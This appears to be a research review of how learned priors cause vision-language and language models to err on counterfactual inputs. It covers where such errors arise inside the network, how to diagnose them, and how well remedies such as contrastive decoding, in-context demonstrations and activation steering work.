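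Amplifying the relevant activations raised the model's accuracy by 21 percentage points, to 79%. The gain was almost as large with the blank picture (19 points), which suggests that most of it didn't come from visual knowledge. Liao and colleagues attribute the probe's success to the model's habit of answering "above". A fixed habit can't be the whole explanation, because "below" was correct for 69% of the items. The probe must have picked up something that varied between the questions, possibly the names of the objects, since a lamp is more often above a table than below it.

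Questions about front and back gave a different result. The model answered 31% correctly with the picture and 45% without it, where guessing would give 50%. It was using the picture but misinterpreting it, so even a score far below chance doesn't prove that a prior is responsible.

### Why the studies disagree about depth

The studies place the decision anywhere from about a third of the way through the network to its last few layers. They measured different things, as the table shows.

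| Study | What the researchers located | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | Where the picture's answer overtakes the prior's, according to the logit lens | 36–71% |
| Vankadaru and DuTell | Where evidence moves from the image positions to the answer position | 53–74% |
| Lietzow and colleagues | Where patching begins to change which source the answer follows | 52–76% |
| Ortu and colleagues | The heads that push most strongly towards either answer | Mostly the final layers |
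| Sudheer and colleagues | Where the preferred answer stops changing | Near the end |

The results differ even for a single model. In LLaVA-1.5, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found with the logit lens that the picture's answer took the lead after about 13 of the 32 layers. Vankadaru and DuTell found by patching that hardly any of the picture's evidence had reached the answer position by then, and that most of it arrived around layer 20. The two teams used different pictures, but the early lead probably doesn't decide the answer.

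Another result from Nooralahzadeh and colleagues fits this explanation. When they patched only the last position, where the model produces its answer, at most 1% of the answers changed from the visible colour to the usual one. If most of the evidence is still at the image positions at that depth, later layers will read it from there and undo the patch. Lietzow and colleagues patched the same position and changed many answers, but mostly in the second half of the network, after much of the evidence should have reached that position.

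The logit lens can also mislead when researchers use it to compare only two words. The answer supported by the picture may score higher than the answer favored by the prior, but this means little if the model is unlikely to write either word next. In LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL2, the answer supported by the picture ranked between 69th and 559th among all tokens even at the last layer.

The very late figure from Sudheer and colleagues is partly due to their definition. They looked for the layer after which the preferred answer never changes, so one late switch between two nearly equal answers is enough to move that layer towards the end. The answer can also settle late without a conflict, since Vankadaru and DuTell found that evidence reaches the answer position in the second half of the network even when the picture matches the model's prior.

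## How can a prior-driven error be recognised?

A model that answers "four" when asked how many legs a five-legged dog has may have relied on its prior, miscounted or misunderstood the question. To find out which, researchers have to change the picture or the question and compare the answers.

### Withholding the input

One check is to ask the question again without the picture or document. If the model gives the same wrong answer, something in the input, such as a misleading passage, probably didn't cause the error. The check doesn't rule out failed perception, because a model that couldn't make out an animal's fifth leg would sensibly fall back on its prior.

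The result also depends on how researchers withhold the picture. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models about pictures without supplying the pictures. The models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers instead told GPT-5.1 that the picture was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in 23 of the 30 subjects in one test and rose in five. Removing the picture without comment is probably the better way to measure the prior, because the model then answers much as it would with a picture.

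The prior doesn't always favour the normal case. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" was a common answer, but diseases, including melanoma and heart attacks, were more common in total. One possible explanation, from *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), is that images often enter training data because they show something noteworthy. A researcher who assumed that the default answer for a skin photograph was "healthy" could look for the bias in the wrong direction.

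### Comparing matched inputs

Researchers can also ask the same question about a usual and an altered version of a picture. A model that does well on the usual versions evidently understands the question and recognises the subject, so a failure to do either doesn't explain its errors on the altered ones. But it may have answered "four" for the ordinary dogs without counting, so researchers also need equally difficult pictures of unfamiliar things, like the plain circles in VI-Probe.

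### Asking for the facts separately

A model may also answer wrongly because it lacks a fact or skill that the question requires. Hu and colleagues tested for this with their probes about scientists in TrapQA. *VLind-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses similar tests with pictures, such as one of the Statue of Liberty holding a sword. The model's answer about the picture counts only if it can first identify a torch as what the statue normally holds, recognise the statue in the picture, and accept the sword when a sentence mentions it. At every stage, the model has to judge both a true and a false statement correctly.

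These stages made a large difference for some models of the time. LLaVA-1.5 13B and InstructBLIP 7B both got about 21% of the final questions right, but on questions where they had passed the earlier stages, LLaVA-1.5 scored 42% and InstructBLIP scored 15%.

The recognition stage tests only whether the model can tell that the statue is in the picture, so a model that fails to detect the sword can still pass. The stage with the sentence removes cases where a model refuses to contradict common sense in any form, although that refusal can itself be prior-driven bias.

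### Looking at which wrong answers the model gives

Wrong answers should cluster on the default answer if a model relies on its prior, and spread over several numbers if it just counts badly. The bias rate in VLMBias measures this clustering. The check works best when the correct count differs from the default by more than one, as it often did in CounterCount, because a miscount by one then can't give the default answer.

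In an invented example that combines these checks, a model counts the legs in 100 clear pictures of altered animals and gives 20 right answers, 70 default answers and 10 other wrong answers. On 100 equally hard pictures of unfamiliar objects, it gets 85 right.

The model made 80 errors on the animals and 15 on the unfamiliar objects. If it would have miscounted 15 of the animals even if they had been unfamiliar, familiarity accounts for 65 of the 80 errors, or about 81%. The remaining 15 could be the 10 other wrong answers plus 5 of the default answers.

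With only 100 pictures in each set, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 54 to 76 percentage points. A bigger uncertainty is whether the two sets are equally hard. If the animals' legs overlap more than the parts of the unfamiliar objects do, a fairer control might have given 60 right answers instead of 85, and familiarity would then account for only 40 of the 80 errors.

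The comparison also can't show which of the 70 default answers familiarity caused, or how. The model may have given the picture too little weight, carried over a prior from the wrong setting, or recognised the animal without counting its legs.

### Does confidence give the error away?

Bayes' rule gives a reason to doubt that a model will be less confident when its prior conflicts with the input. In the earlier example with invented odds, a model that gave the picture half its proper weight put the probability of four legs at 76%. At a tenth of the proper weight, the probability would be about 98%. So the more the model neglects the picture, the more confident it is in the wrong answer. This fits the results from TrapQA, where detectors that looked for uncertainty did little better than chance.

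*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* looked for confident errors on trivia questions that small open models could answer. The researchers selected questions that a model answered correctly every time they repeated them. They then asked these questions again with a new introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and kept the ones the model now got wrong.

One study measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the next most probable token, and how closely repeated answers agreed in meaning. For each measure, the study set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still above the threshold.

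In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) extended this work by sorting hallucinations by both knowledge and certainty. They asked each question six times and counted it as known if all six answers were right, and as unknown if none were. For Llama 3.1 8B, 66% of the questions in one collection and 31% in another counted as known. They then tried different prompts, including some that simply told the model to be accurate, and Llama and two similar models got 3 to 14% of the known questions wrong.

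Simhi and colleagues then used only prompts that resembled ordinary requests and added versions of the models trained to follow instructions. On average, 9 to 43% of the errors on known questions were high-certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. High-certainty errors are therefore a large share of the errors on known questions, but they probably occur on no more than a few percent of known questions.

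Simhi and colleagues tested their division between known and unknown questions by shifting the models' activations towards the average pattern for right answers. In one dataset, this corrected 13 to 21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5 to 7% of those on unknown ones. The shift shouldn't add any facts, so the difference suggests that the models had more of the relevant knowledge for the known questions.

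A confident error on a question the model can answer correctly isn't necessarily prior-driven. Llama normally gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful. Nothing in the prompt supports one animal over the other, and the Arctic fox isn't obviously the more familiar choice. Mistral changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific. A prior is a more plausible cause of that error, because most deep ocean trenches are in the Pacific, but the experiment didn't test this.

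### Asking the same question again

Models usually choose each token partly at random, so asking a question several times can give different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used this to detect errors. Their method groups the answers by meaning and calculates

$$H=-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$$

where *p*(*c*) is the probability of an answer with meaning *c*. When asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. If it gave each answer half the time, *H* would be about 0.69. If every answer had the same meaning, *H* would be 0.

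The method detected errors fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.79. But Farquhar and colleagues designed it for arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and they state that it doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong.

A strong prior can produce the same error nearly every time. If a model assigns a 98% probability to "four" when counting the legs of a dog that does not have four, there is an 82% chance that ten attempts will all give that answer. The model would be just as consistent with an ordinary dog. Repeating the question only measures how much the answer varies by chance, so exposing the prior requires changing the input.

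In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well detectors find errors that a model repeats in 15 sampled answers. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors and 0.82 to 0.92 on less consistent ones. Much of this gap arises because semantic entropy measures disagreement between answers, and the researchers selected the first group for agreement. More informatively, a detector based on token probabilities also did worse on the consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.63, compared with 0.65 to 0.86 on the others. In tests on science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones.

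A second model can sometimes help detect an error. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Tan and colleagues found that errors were easier to detect when they added information from a second model's activations. A second model is less likely to help with the five-legged dog, since nearly every model has learned that dogs have four legs. Tan and colleagues also don't establish what causes the consistent errors, so agreement between models isn't enough to identify an error as prior-driven.

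### Sorting errors by source

*PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 9,448 items in 65 tasks, designed to isolate four sources of hallucination in text. Some questions test for missing knowledge, such as those about fictional people or news from after a model's training. Others target facts a model may have learned wrongly or may confuse. Reasoning questions include all the facts needed in the prompt, and instruction questions combine demands about format, length and language.

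The 24 models had different weaknesses. GPT-5.2 had an error rate of 5.6% on missing knowledge and 24.7% on reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average across the four categories, at 13.9%. Separating the categories also shows when a model improves in one but gets worse in others. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on worked maths problems, its error rate fell from 95% to 89% on maths but rose from 43% to 67% on wrongly learned facts.

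PRISM has no separate category for prior-driven errors. Wu and colleagues discuss them under wrong knowledge, describing cases where a strong prior leads the model to give a memorised answer despite contrary evidence in the prompt. But the memorised answer may be true in general, such as that dogs have four legs. If a model recites the solution to a familiar puzzle that has been altered, that would probably count as a reasoning error instead.

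The categories record which ability a question was meant to test, and the same prior could cause failures in more than one of them. Wu and colleagues' direct evidence for the influence of priors is also limited. They show that a model spread its attention over general words instead of the decisive ones, but this doesn't establish that the prior caused the error.

### Measuring each model against its own prior

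Most tests of prior-driven bias assume that every model has the same prior and measure only how often each model is right. *Seeing is Believing* argues that this makes models look less dependent on their priors than they are. When the researchers asked the questions without the pictures, different models gave the same answer less than 80% of the time. One small model's prior was that dolphins are pink, so a picture of a pink dolphin can't test whether that model can overcome its prior.

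They also found that models could answer more than 15% of the items in existing collections correctly without the picture. Some of these answers were lucky guesses, and in other cases the word "unusual" in the question gave the answer away. Suppose the model in the invented example had identified 10 of the 100 animals correctly without the pictures, and gave the same 10 answers with them. Only 10 of its 20 correct answers would then come from the other 90 animals, so its accuracy on those would be 11% instead of 20%.

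Asadi and colleagues took three existing tests and removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the picture. This eliminated about three-quarters of each test. Some of these removals were due to luck, since if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about half the questions. On the remaining questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the pictures, down from 61.5% on the full set and below the roughly 20% expected from guessing. The low score suggests that GPT-5.1 often repeated the answer it gave without the picture, which was wrong for every remaining question.

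*Seeing is Believing* introduces ViSiP-Bench, a set of 4,500 pictures of rare but possible scenes, with multiple-choice questions. Each model first answers without the picture, and the researchers exclude the questions it gets right. They then measure how often the model repeats its first answer when it receives the picture. GPT-5.5 did so on 26% of the remaining questions and answered 70% correctly. About 87% of its errors therefore matched its prior, whereas picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. Across the 24 models tested, this share ranged from about 81% to 95%.

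The overall figures mostly suggest that larger models rely less on their priors, although the researchers conclude that they don't. In the InternVL3.5 family, the smallest model repeated its first answer on 52% of the questions and the largest on 30%. The researchers' conclusion fits better for particular subjects, where larger models sometimes did no better than smaller ones.

Accuracy also misses changes too small to alter the answer. For models that reveal their probabilities, ViSiP-Bench therefore measures how much the picture raises the log-odds of the correct answer. If a picture raises the odds from 1 to 10,000 to 1 to 2, a 5,000-fold increase, the model may still answer wrongly. Barua and colleagues measured evidence in a similar way. Neither measure can distinguish failed perception from underweighting, so the log-odds measure doesn't replace a control with unfamiliar objects.

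## What reduces the bias, and at what cost?

Any method that steers a model away from its default answer will help on pictures of five-legged dogs. Even a rule banning the answer "four" would help, but it would fail on ordinary dogs. Telling GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge had roughly that effect in the VI-Probe test, where accuracy rose on altered size illusions but fell by more on the originals. Remedies therefore need to be scored separately on conflict items, where the prior is wrong, and on ordinary items, where it is right.

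How to weigh the two scores depends on how common each kind of item is. If a remedy gains *g* percentage points on conflict items and loses *l* points on ordinary ones, it raises overall accuracy only when the share of conflict items is larger than

$$\frac{l}{g+l}$$

A remedy that gains 30 points on odd cases and loses 3 on ordinary ones improves overall accuracy only if more than about 9% of cases are odd. Far fewer than 9% of dogs have an unusual number of legs, so this remedy would make a model slightly worse on dogs in general. It could still be worth using if people mostly ask about odd cases, or if mistakes on odd cases do more harm.

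### Larger models

Making models larger did not always help. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes the 11 winning tasks and suggests four causes. One is a "strong prior", meaning a model uses memorised information instead of following the instructions in its prompt.

*inverse scaling prize second round winners* reproduces a prompt from a task called Memo Trap. The prompt asks for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in the word "heavy". The model has to choose between "heavy" and "fonder", and larger models more often chose "fonder". Two similar tasks ask the model to repeat an ungrammatical sentence exactly, or to use a familiar symbol with a new meaning. Larger models fit their training text more closely, so they expect the quote's usual ending more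 strongly. A small model that hasn't memorised the quote should get about half of these two-way choices right by guessing.

The trend can reverse at still larger sizes. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) offers an explanation it calls speculative. Each prompt contains an easy task, such as finishing a famous quote, and the harder task the user actually wants. Small models can do neither, medium-sized models can do only the easy one, and the largest can ignore the easy one and do the harder one.

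*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) retested the prize tasks on models that reason before answering, and varied how long they reasoned. Accuracy mostly stayed level or rose with more reasoning. Results on the strong-prior tasks were mixed, although every model improved at repeating ungrammatical sentences. The paper also introduced new tasks on which longer reasoning made models less accurate.

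### Longer reasoning

Reasoning can reduce the bias by leading a model to write out a fact that contradicts its first answer. In TrapQA, more thinking seems to have helped Claude in this way, but giving it the scientists' profiles helped more. Reasoning may help less with pictures, because most models reason only in words.

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. All eight scored lower than the originals on five tests of perception. Scores fell less for models trained only by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, than for those that had first learned to imitate worked examples.

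The reasoning models also attended less to the picture and more to the words of the instruction. To test whether length mattered, Liu and colleagues made the same model reason for more or less time. They recorded its activations during long and short reasoning, took the average difference, and added or subtracted a small multiple of it as the model worked. As reasoning got longer, accuracy generally rose and then fell, and it peaked earlier on perception tasks than on maths. One model correctly reported a grey wall after reasoning normally but got it wrong when made to reason for longer. Leaving the reasoning section empty also lowered accuracy, so some reasoning helped even on perception.

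The experiment on length is better evidence than the comparison with the original models, because the originals also had different training. The attention results are harder to interpret. As a model writes more text, it has more words to attend to, so the picture's share of attention will tend to shrink even if the model still uses the picture well.

It is also unclear how many of the extra errors came from a prior. In one case, a reasoning model counted three people in a picture of four, which looks like ordinary miscounting. In VLMBias, default answers became rarer as reasoning got longer, even when accuracy was falling. Long reasoning may therefore reduce prior-driven errors while adding other kinds.

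*Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) also found that reasoning models attend less to the picture than their original versions do. But when the written reasoning contained no invented objects, the final answer almost never contained any either. This suggests that the errors start when the model first describes the picture in its reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) attributes more of the hallucination to "divergent thinking", in which the reasoning branches into new ideas. If fading attention is the problem, one remedy is to keep the picture available for longer. *From Perception to Reasoning* (2025) describes one such method, Take-along Visual Conditioning, which carries compressed image information into the later stages of reasoning.

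Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models usually combine reasoning and perception better. Their fairest comparison is between two sizes of Ocean-R1 trained on the same amount of data. The version with 3 billion parameters scored 52.8% on perception and 45.6% on reasoning, and the version with 7 billion scored 62.3% and 51.8%. However, R1-OneVision, which also has 7 billion parameters, did no better than the weakest small model on their combined measure. These tests also don't separate conflict items from ordinary ones, so a higher score may only reflect better visual perception.

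### Examples in the prompt

A prompt can include a few solved examples, called demonstrations, before the real question. A picture of a five-legged dog with the answer "five" suggests that the task is to count. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, using 650 ordinary and 510 altered pictures. The questions covered animals' legs and colours, the shapes of traffic signs, the directions objects face and their positions relative to one another.

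Where possible, half of the demonstrations were ordinary and half altered, and each answer appeared equally often. A model therefore couldn't improve just by learning that one answer was more common. With 16 demonstrations, the largest version of Qwen3-VL (235 billion parameters) gained 27.2 percentage points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. The table shows the change in percentage points for each task.

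| Task | 32B, altered | 32B, ordinary | 235B, altered | 235B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | +32.6 | −7.0 | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Colour | +15.3 | −3.8 | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Shape | +12.3 | 0 | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Direction | +21.0 | −0.5 | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Relative position | +5.2 | −0.2 | +12.3 | +2.9 |

On most tasks this is a large gain with little or no drawback. Counting is the exception. For both models, the formula above implies that the demonstrations raise overall accuracy on counting only if more than about 18% of the animals have an unusual number of legs.

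Wang and colleagues conclude that the models could already read the altered pictures and that demonstrations stopped the prior from dominating. The demonstrations may lead a model to give the picture more weight, or they may change its prior. When half of the examples show altered animals, a sensible observer would expect the next animal to be altered too and would need less evidence to answer "five". A changed prior also fits the losses on ordinary animals, because a prior that no longer favors four legs would not correct a miscount. Demonstrations with only ordinary animals would help separate the two explanations, since they would still show that the task is to count.

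Some evidence from inside the models supports the first explanation. With demonstrations, the models attended less to the parts of the picture that identified the animal and more to the parts that showed the answer, such as the legs. In a separate test without demonstrations, when the researchers stopped the models from attending to the identifying parts, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy on counting rose from 40.9% to 58.8%, and Qwen3-VL 32B's rose by 14.2 points. Blocking the same number of other image tokens at random worked less well on all five tasks. The gain from blocking the identifying parts resembles the gain in VLMBias from cropping a picture to the legs. But the scores combine ordinary and altered pictures, so we can't tell whether the blocking made the ordinary ones harder.

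Demonstrations can't supply an ability that the model lacks. They helped less with animals that had four or five legs than with those that had fewer. On plain shapes, where the model had no prior to overcome, demonstrations had an inconsistent effect on counts from 8 to 16 and lowered accuracy for some numbers, such as 10 and 15. This limit could explain why two examples and a hint almost eliminated o4-mini's default answers in VLMBias but barely raised its accuracy.

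Small models also benefited less, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL lost 11.5 points on altered pictures in the direction task. Shuffling the answers in the demonstrations hardly changed small models' performance, so these models were probably learning little from the examples beyond the format. Using 32 pictures also takes up much of the prompt and slows the model down.

### Contrastive decoding

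Contrastive decoding changes how the model picks each token and requires no further training. The model processes the question twice, once with the input and once without it or with a damaged copy. Each time it gives every possible token a score, which it would normally convert into a probability. The method then combines the two:

$$\text{adjusted score}=(1+\alpha)\times\text{score with input}-\alpha\times\text{score without input}$$

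The number α sets the strength of the correction, and researchers often use 1. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model is given a clear picture of a five-legged dog.

| Answer | With picture | Without picture | Adjusted, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2 × 3.0 − 3.5 = 2.5 |
| Five | 2.6 | 0.5 | 2 × 2.6 − 0.5 = 4.7 |

With the picture but no adjustment, "four" leads by 0.4, even though the picture raises the score for "five" from 0.5 to 2.6. After the adjustment, "five" leads by 2.2.

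The difference between two scores is the log-odds of the two answers, so the method fits the earlier version of Bayes' rule. Write *E* for the picture's effect on the log-odds and π for the prior. The log-odds are *E* + π with the picture and π without it, and the adjustment gives:

$$(1+\alpha)(E+\pi)-\alpha\pi=(1+\alpha)E+\pi$$

Contrastive decoding multiplies the evidence by 1 + α and leaves the prior at full weight, although it is often described as subtracting the prior. In the example, the evidence *E* is 2.6 in favour of five and the prior π is 3.0 in favour of four. Setting α = 1 doubles the evidence, which gives 5.2 − 3.0 = 2.2 in favour of five. This is exactly the right correction for a model that gives the picture half its proper weight, but an overcorrection for one that already weighs the picture correctly.

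The same adjustment can also make a correct answer wrong. Suppose the dog is an ordinary one with four legs, half in shadow, with a tail that looks a little like a leg. The scores without the picture are still 3.5 for four and 0.5 for five. With the picture they are 2.6 and 1.6, so the model correctly answers "four" with a probability of about 73%. The adjusted scores are 2 × 2.6 − 3.5 = 1.7 for four and 2 × 1.6 − 0.5 = 2.7 for five. The model now answers "five", because the adjustment has doubled the effect of weak and misleading evidence. With a completely blank picture, the adjustment would change nothing, since the scores with and without the picture would be the same.

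Most versions include a plausibility constraint, which discards any token whose probability, given the undamaged input, is less than some fraction of the top token's, often a tenth. This prevents the subtraction from promoting nonsense, but it also means the method can't correct the most confident errors. If the correct answer is "five" but the model gives "four" a probability of 98% and "five" 2%, the constraint removes "five" before the correction begins.

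### More answers of "yes"

Researchers have mostly judged contrastive decoding with POPE, a test that asks whether a named object is in a picture. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) explains that half of the questions name an object that is present and half name one that is absent. The absent objects can be anything in the "random" version, but in the "adversarial" version they are things that usually accompany what the picture shows, such as a refrigerator in a kitchen, so these questions are close to conflict items.

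In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue that the method's gains on POPE come from the model answering "yes" more often. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with visual contrastive decoding, which uses a noisy copy of the picture in place of the missing input. The model always gave its most probable answer.

| Questions | Method | Accuracy | Answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Ordinary | 87.1% | 39.2% |
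| COCO, random | Contrastive | 88.6% | 46.4% |
| COCO, adversarial | Ordinary | 83.6% | 42.6% |
| COCO, adversarial | Contrastive | 81.9% | 53.1% |
| GQA, adversarial | Ordinary | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| GQA, adversarial | Contrastive | 78.0% | 63.3% |

The correct answer is "yes" half the time. A model that answers "yes" to only 39% of the questions misses many objects that are present, so pushing it towards "yes" can raise its accuracy even if it gets no better at recognizing objects. On the GQA questions, where the model already answered "yes" too often, the same push lowered its accuracy.

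The effect on hallucination is worse than the accuracy figures suggest. Accuracy and the share of "yes" answers together determine how often the model reported an object that wasn't there. This rate rose from about 2% to about 8% of absent objects on the random COCO questions, and from 9% to 21% on the adversarial ones. The method also found more of the objects that were present.

Yin and colleagues matched or nearly matched the gains from contrastive decoding with methods that couldn't improve the model's vision. One method added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and another changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. On random questions with LLaVA-1.5-13B, the added sentence raised accuracy by 3.5 points, while contrastive decoding raised it by 2.5.

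The push towards "yes" probably comes from the noisy pictures. When the model received only the noisy copies of the random COCO pictures, it answered "yes" just 28% of the time, which is sensible because a chair is hard to find in noise. But this means the noisy copy supplies some evidence for "no" instead of measuring only the prior, and the method subtracts that evidence too.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, checked whether the correction distinguishes hallucinations from correct answers, using the questions to which LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes". The noisy-picture method pushed 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further towards "yes", and its average push was almost the same for hallucinated answers (3.3 in log-odds) as for correct ones (3.6). Adding the same well-chosen constant to every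 question's "yes" score, without using any information about the pictures, gave 86.9% accuracy, higher than any of the three contrastive methods they tested. They chose that constant on the same questions, which gives it a small advantage.

They also tested written descriptions of pictures. When LLaVA picked its words partly at random, 57.4% of its descriptions mentioned an object that wasn't there. Contrastive decoding lowered this only to 57.2%, while the plausibility constraint alone lowered it to 53.4%. Always picking the most probable word gave the lowest rate, 50.0%. The constraint removes improbable words, which makes random choice more like always picking the most probable word. Researchers who compare contrastive decoding with unconstrained random choice could therefore credit the subtraction with an improvement that comes from the constraint.

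These critiques mostly concern small open models and questions about whether an object is present. Neither group tested counterfactual images. The subtraction might still work as intended if the baseline truly removes the input and the question is something like how many legs a dog has. But the experiments show that a higher POPE score is poor evidence that the subtraction has worked.

### Image-biased decoding

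*IBD*, by Zhu, Ji and colleagues, strengthens the picture's influence in the second run, whereas other methods weaken it. The second copy of the model gives each image token about seven times as much weight, relative to the words, as the first copy does. The method, image-biased decoding, then favours words that become more probable in the second copy. In one example, the model is describing a desk with a laptop and a monitor and is about to add a keyboard, which the picture doesn't show. Strengthening the picture's influence raises the score of "plant", and there is a plant in the picture.

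The researchers also measured where this comparison fails. The correct word got the biggest boost 70 to 79% of the time, depending on the model, when it was a content word, such as a noun or adjective, but only 18 to 25% of the time when it was a grammatical word, such as "the" or "to". The picture gives little information about which grammatical word should come next, so the language prior is usually the better guide. The comparison was also unreliable when the two copies nearly agreed. They often agree because the prior is right, as when the prior favors a keyboard next to a computer and the picture shows one.

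Image-biased decoding therefore reduces the correction in both situations. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that mention an object that is not in the image. Beam search, the second method, keeps several candidate sentences and returns the most probable one.

| Method | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 | Shikra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable word | 30.0 | 24.2 | 20.6 | 22.0 |
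| Beam search | 21.4 | 23.6 | 18.8 | 20.2 |
| Image-biased, same correction everywhere | 19.5 | 23.3 | 18.0 | 18.9 |
| Image-biased, adjusted correction | 15.0 | 21.0 | 12.7 | 13.2 |

Correcting every word equally worked only slightly better than beam search. Most of the further improvement came from not correcting the prior where it was likely to be right. These baselines include always picking the most probable word, so the criticism about random choice doesn't apply here. Part of the gain came from extra training, because the researchers tuned the second copy on descriptions from the same image collection they used for testing. Without this step, LLaVA-1.5's figure was 15.8.

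Giving the picture more weight can cause the opposite error. Zhu and colleagues showed LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo playing table tennis and asked whether he was a professional table tennis player. The model named him correctly but answered yes. When they cropped out the bat, it called him a professional footballer. The question was about his career, so the model's prior knowledge should have outweighed the picture. Image-biased decoding has no correction for such cases, and tests that ask only for descriptions rarely include them.

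### Weakening parts of the network

In Vankadaru and DuTell's tests, amplifying the attention heads that carry the picture's answer corrected only a minority of prior-driven choices. In *FADE*, Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried weakening the feed-forward blocks instead. They examined LLaVA-1.5-7B on 50 adversarial POPE questions, of which it had answered 40 correctly and 10 wrongly. Attention pushed towards the correct answer in both groups. The feed-forward blocks in layers 16 to 22 pushed towards the correct answer when the model was right (by 8.4 on average) and towards the wrong answer when it was wrong (by 3.5). Guo and colleagues conclude that these blocks are the source of language priors.

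Ten errors is a small sample for such a general claim. If a model gives a wrong answer even though attention favours the right one, some other part of the model must have favoured the wrong one, and the feed-forward blocks are the main other part. This shows where the wrong answer gained support, but not that the support came from a language prior.

FADE multiplies the output of a chosen block by a number below 1. For POPE, the researchers kept 40% of the output of layer 18. Their measurements suggest that this might weaken right answers more than wrong ones. That block contributed 6.0 towards the correct answer when the model was right and 2.4 towards the wrong answer when it was wrong, so removing 60% would take away about 3.6 of support from right answers and only 1.4 from wrong ones. The method can still help overall if the model usually favours right answers by a wide margin and wrong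 ones by a narrow one.

The effects were small. On adversarial questions about three sets of pictures, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose by 0.1 points on one set and fell by 0.9 and 0.4 on the others. The share of its descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 49.8% to 46.6%. A model can lower that share by mentioning fewer objects, so it has to be read alongside the share of real objects mentioned, which also fell, from 80.6% to 78.7%. A rival method, VISTA, cut the share of descriptions with an absent object to 19.2%, but it also cut the share of real objects mentioned to 62.6%.

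FADE's effect nearly disappeared on some newer models. On Qwen2.5-VL, the average POPE score rose from 87.7 to 87.8, and the share of descriptions that mentioned absent objects didn't change. That share fell from 57.4% to 55.8% on Qwen3-VL and rose from 29.2% to 31.0% on InternVL3. The best setting also varied by task, so a user would have to know the kind of task in advance. The researchers removed all of one block's output for descriptions, but only 2% for a broad test of perception.

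Contrastive decoding had one large success in the same experiments, cutting the rate on Qwen3-VL from 57.4% to 26.6%. Some of that drop could come from shorter or vaguer descriptions. Contrastive decoding also lowered the model's score on adversarial POPE questions from 88.0 to 87.4. It more than doubles the response time, while FADE adds about 3%.

*Prior Directions* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) achieved a much higher success rate in a narrower setting. The researchers gave four models a current screenshot and asked which region contained a button or other item. Some prompts also stated that the item had been in a different region earlier. Adding this statement changed between 4% and 34% of the answers that models had gotten right without it, depending on the model and the wording, and most of the new answers named the outdated region. As in DO-Bench, the "prior" here is a sentence in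 the prompt, not an expectation learned in training.

The researchers compared each model's activations after the outdated statement with its activations after an irrelevant sentence, and used the differences to find 16 main directions in which the outdated statement moved the activations. They then moved the activations partway back along those directions, in the later layers and only at the last position before the answer. This restored the correct answer in 60 of 66 cases, compared with 7 for a random change of the same size.

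This edit isn't a practical remedy, because it needs the activations from a second run on the same screenshot without the misleading sentence. The researchers included only cases where the model answered correctly in that second run, so anyone who has it already has the right answer. For this reason, Gong and colleagues present the edit as a diagnostic. They also tested it only on failures, so the 60 of 66 result doesn't measure the edit's effect when the statement in the prompt is true.

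### Training on altered cases

The remedies so far mostly adjust a model after it has been trained. Training on counterfactual images would change the prior itself. In the earlier example with captions, exceptions were so rare that training did little to reward counting legs. Adding images of altered animals would reward it more.

A modest number of exceptions in the training data might be enough to reduce the bias. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues on artificial patterns, the relative error rate grew with the logarithm of the ratio of common to rare examples. If the same relationship held for pictures, going from 100 to 300 altered dogs per 10,000 ordinary ones would help as much as going from 300 to 900.

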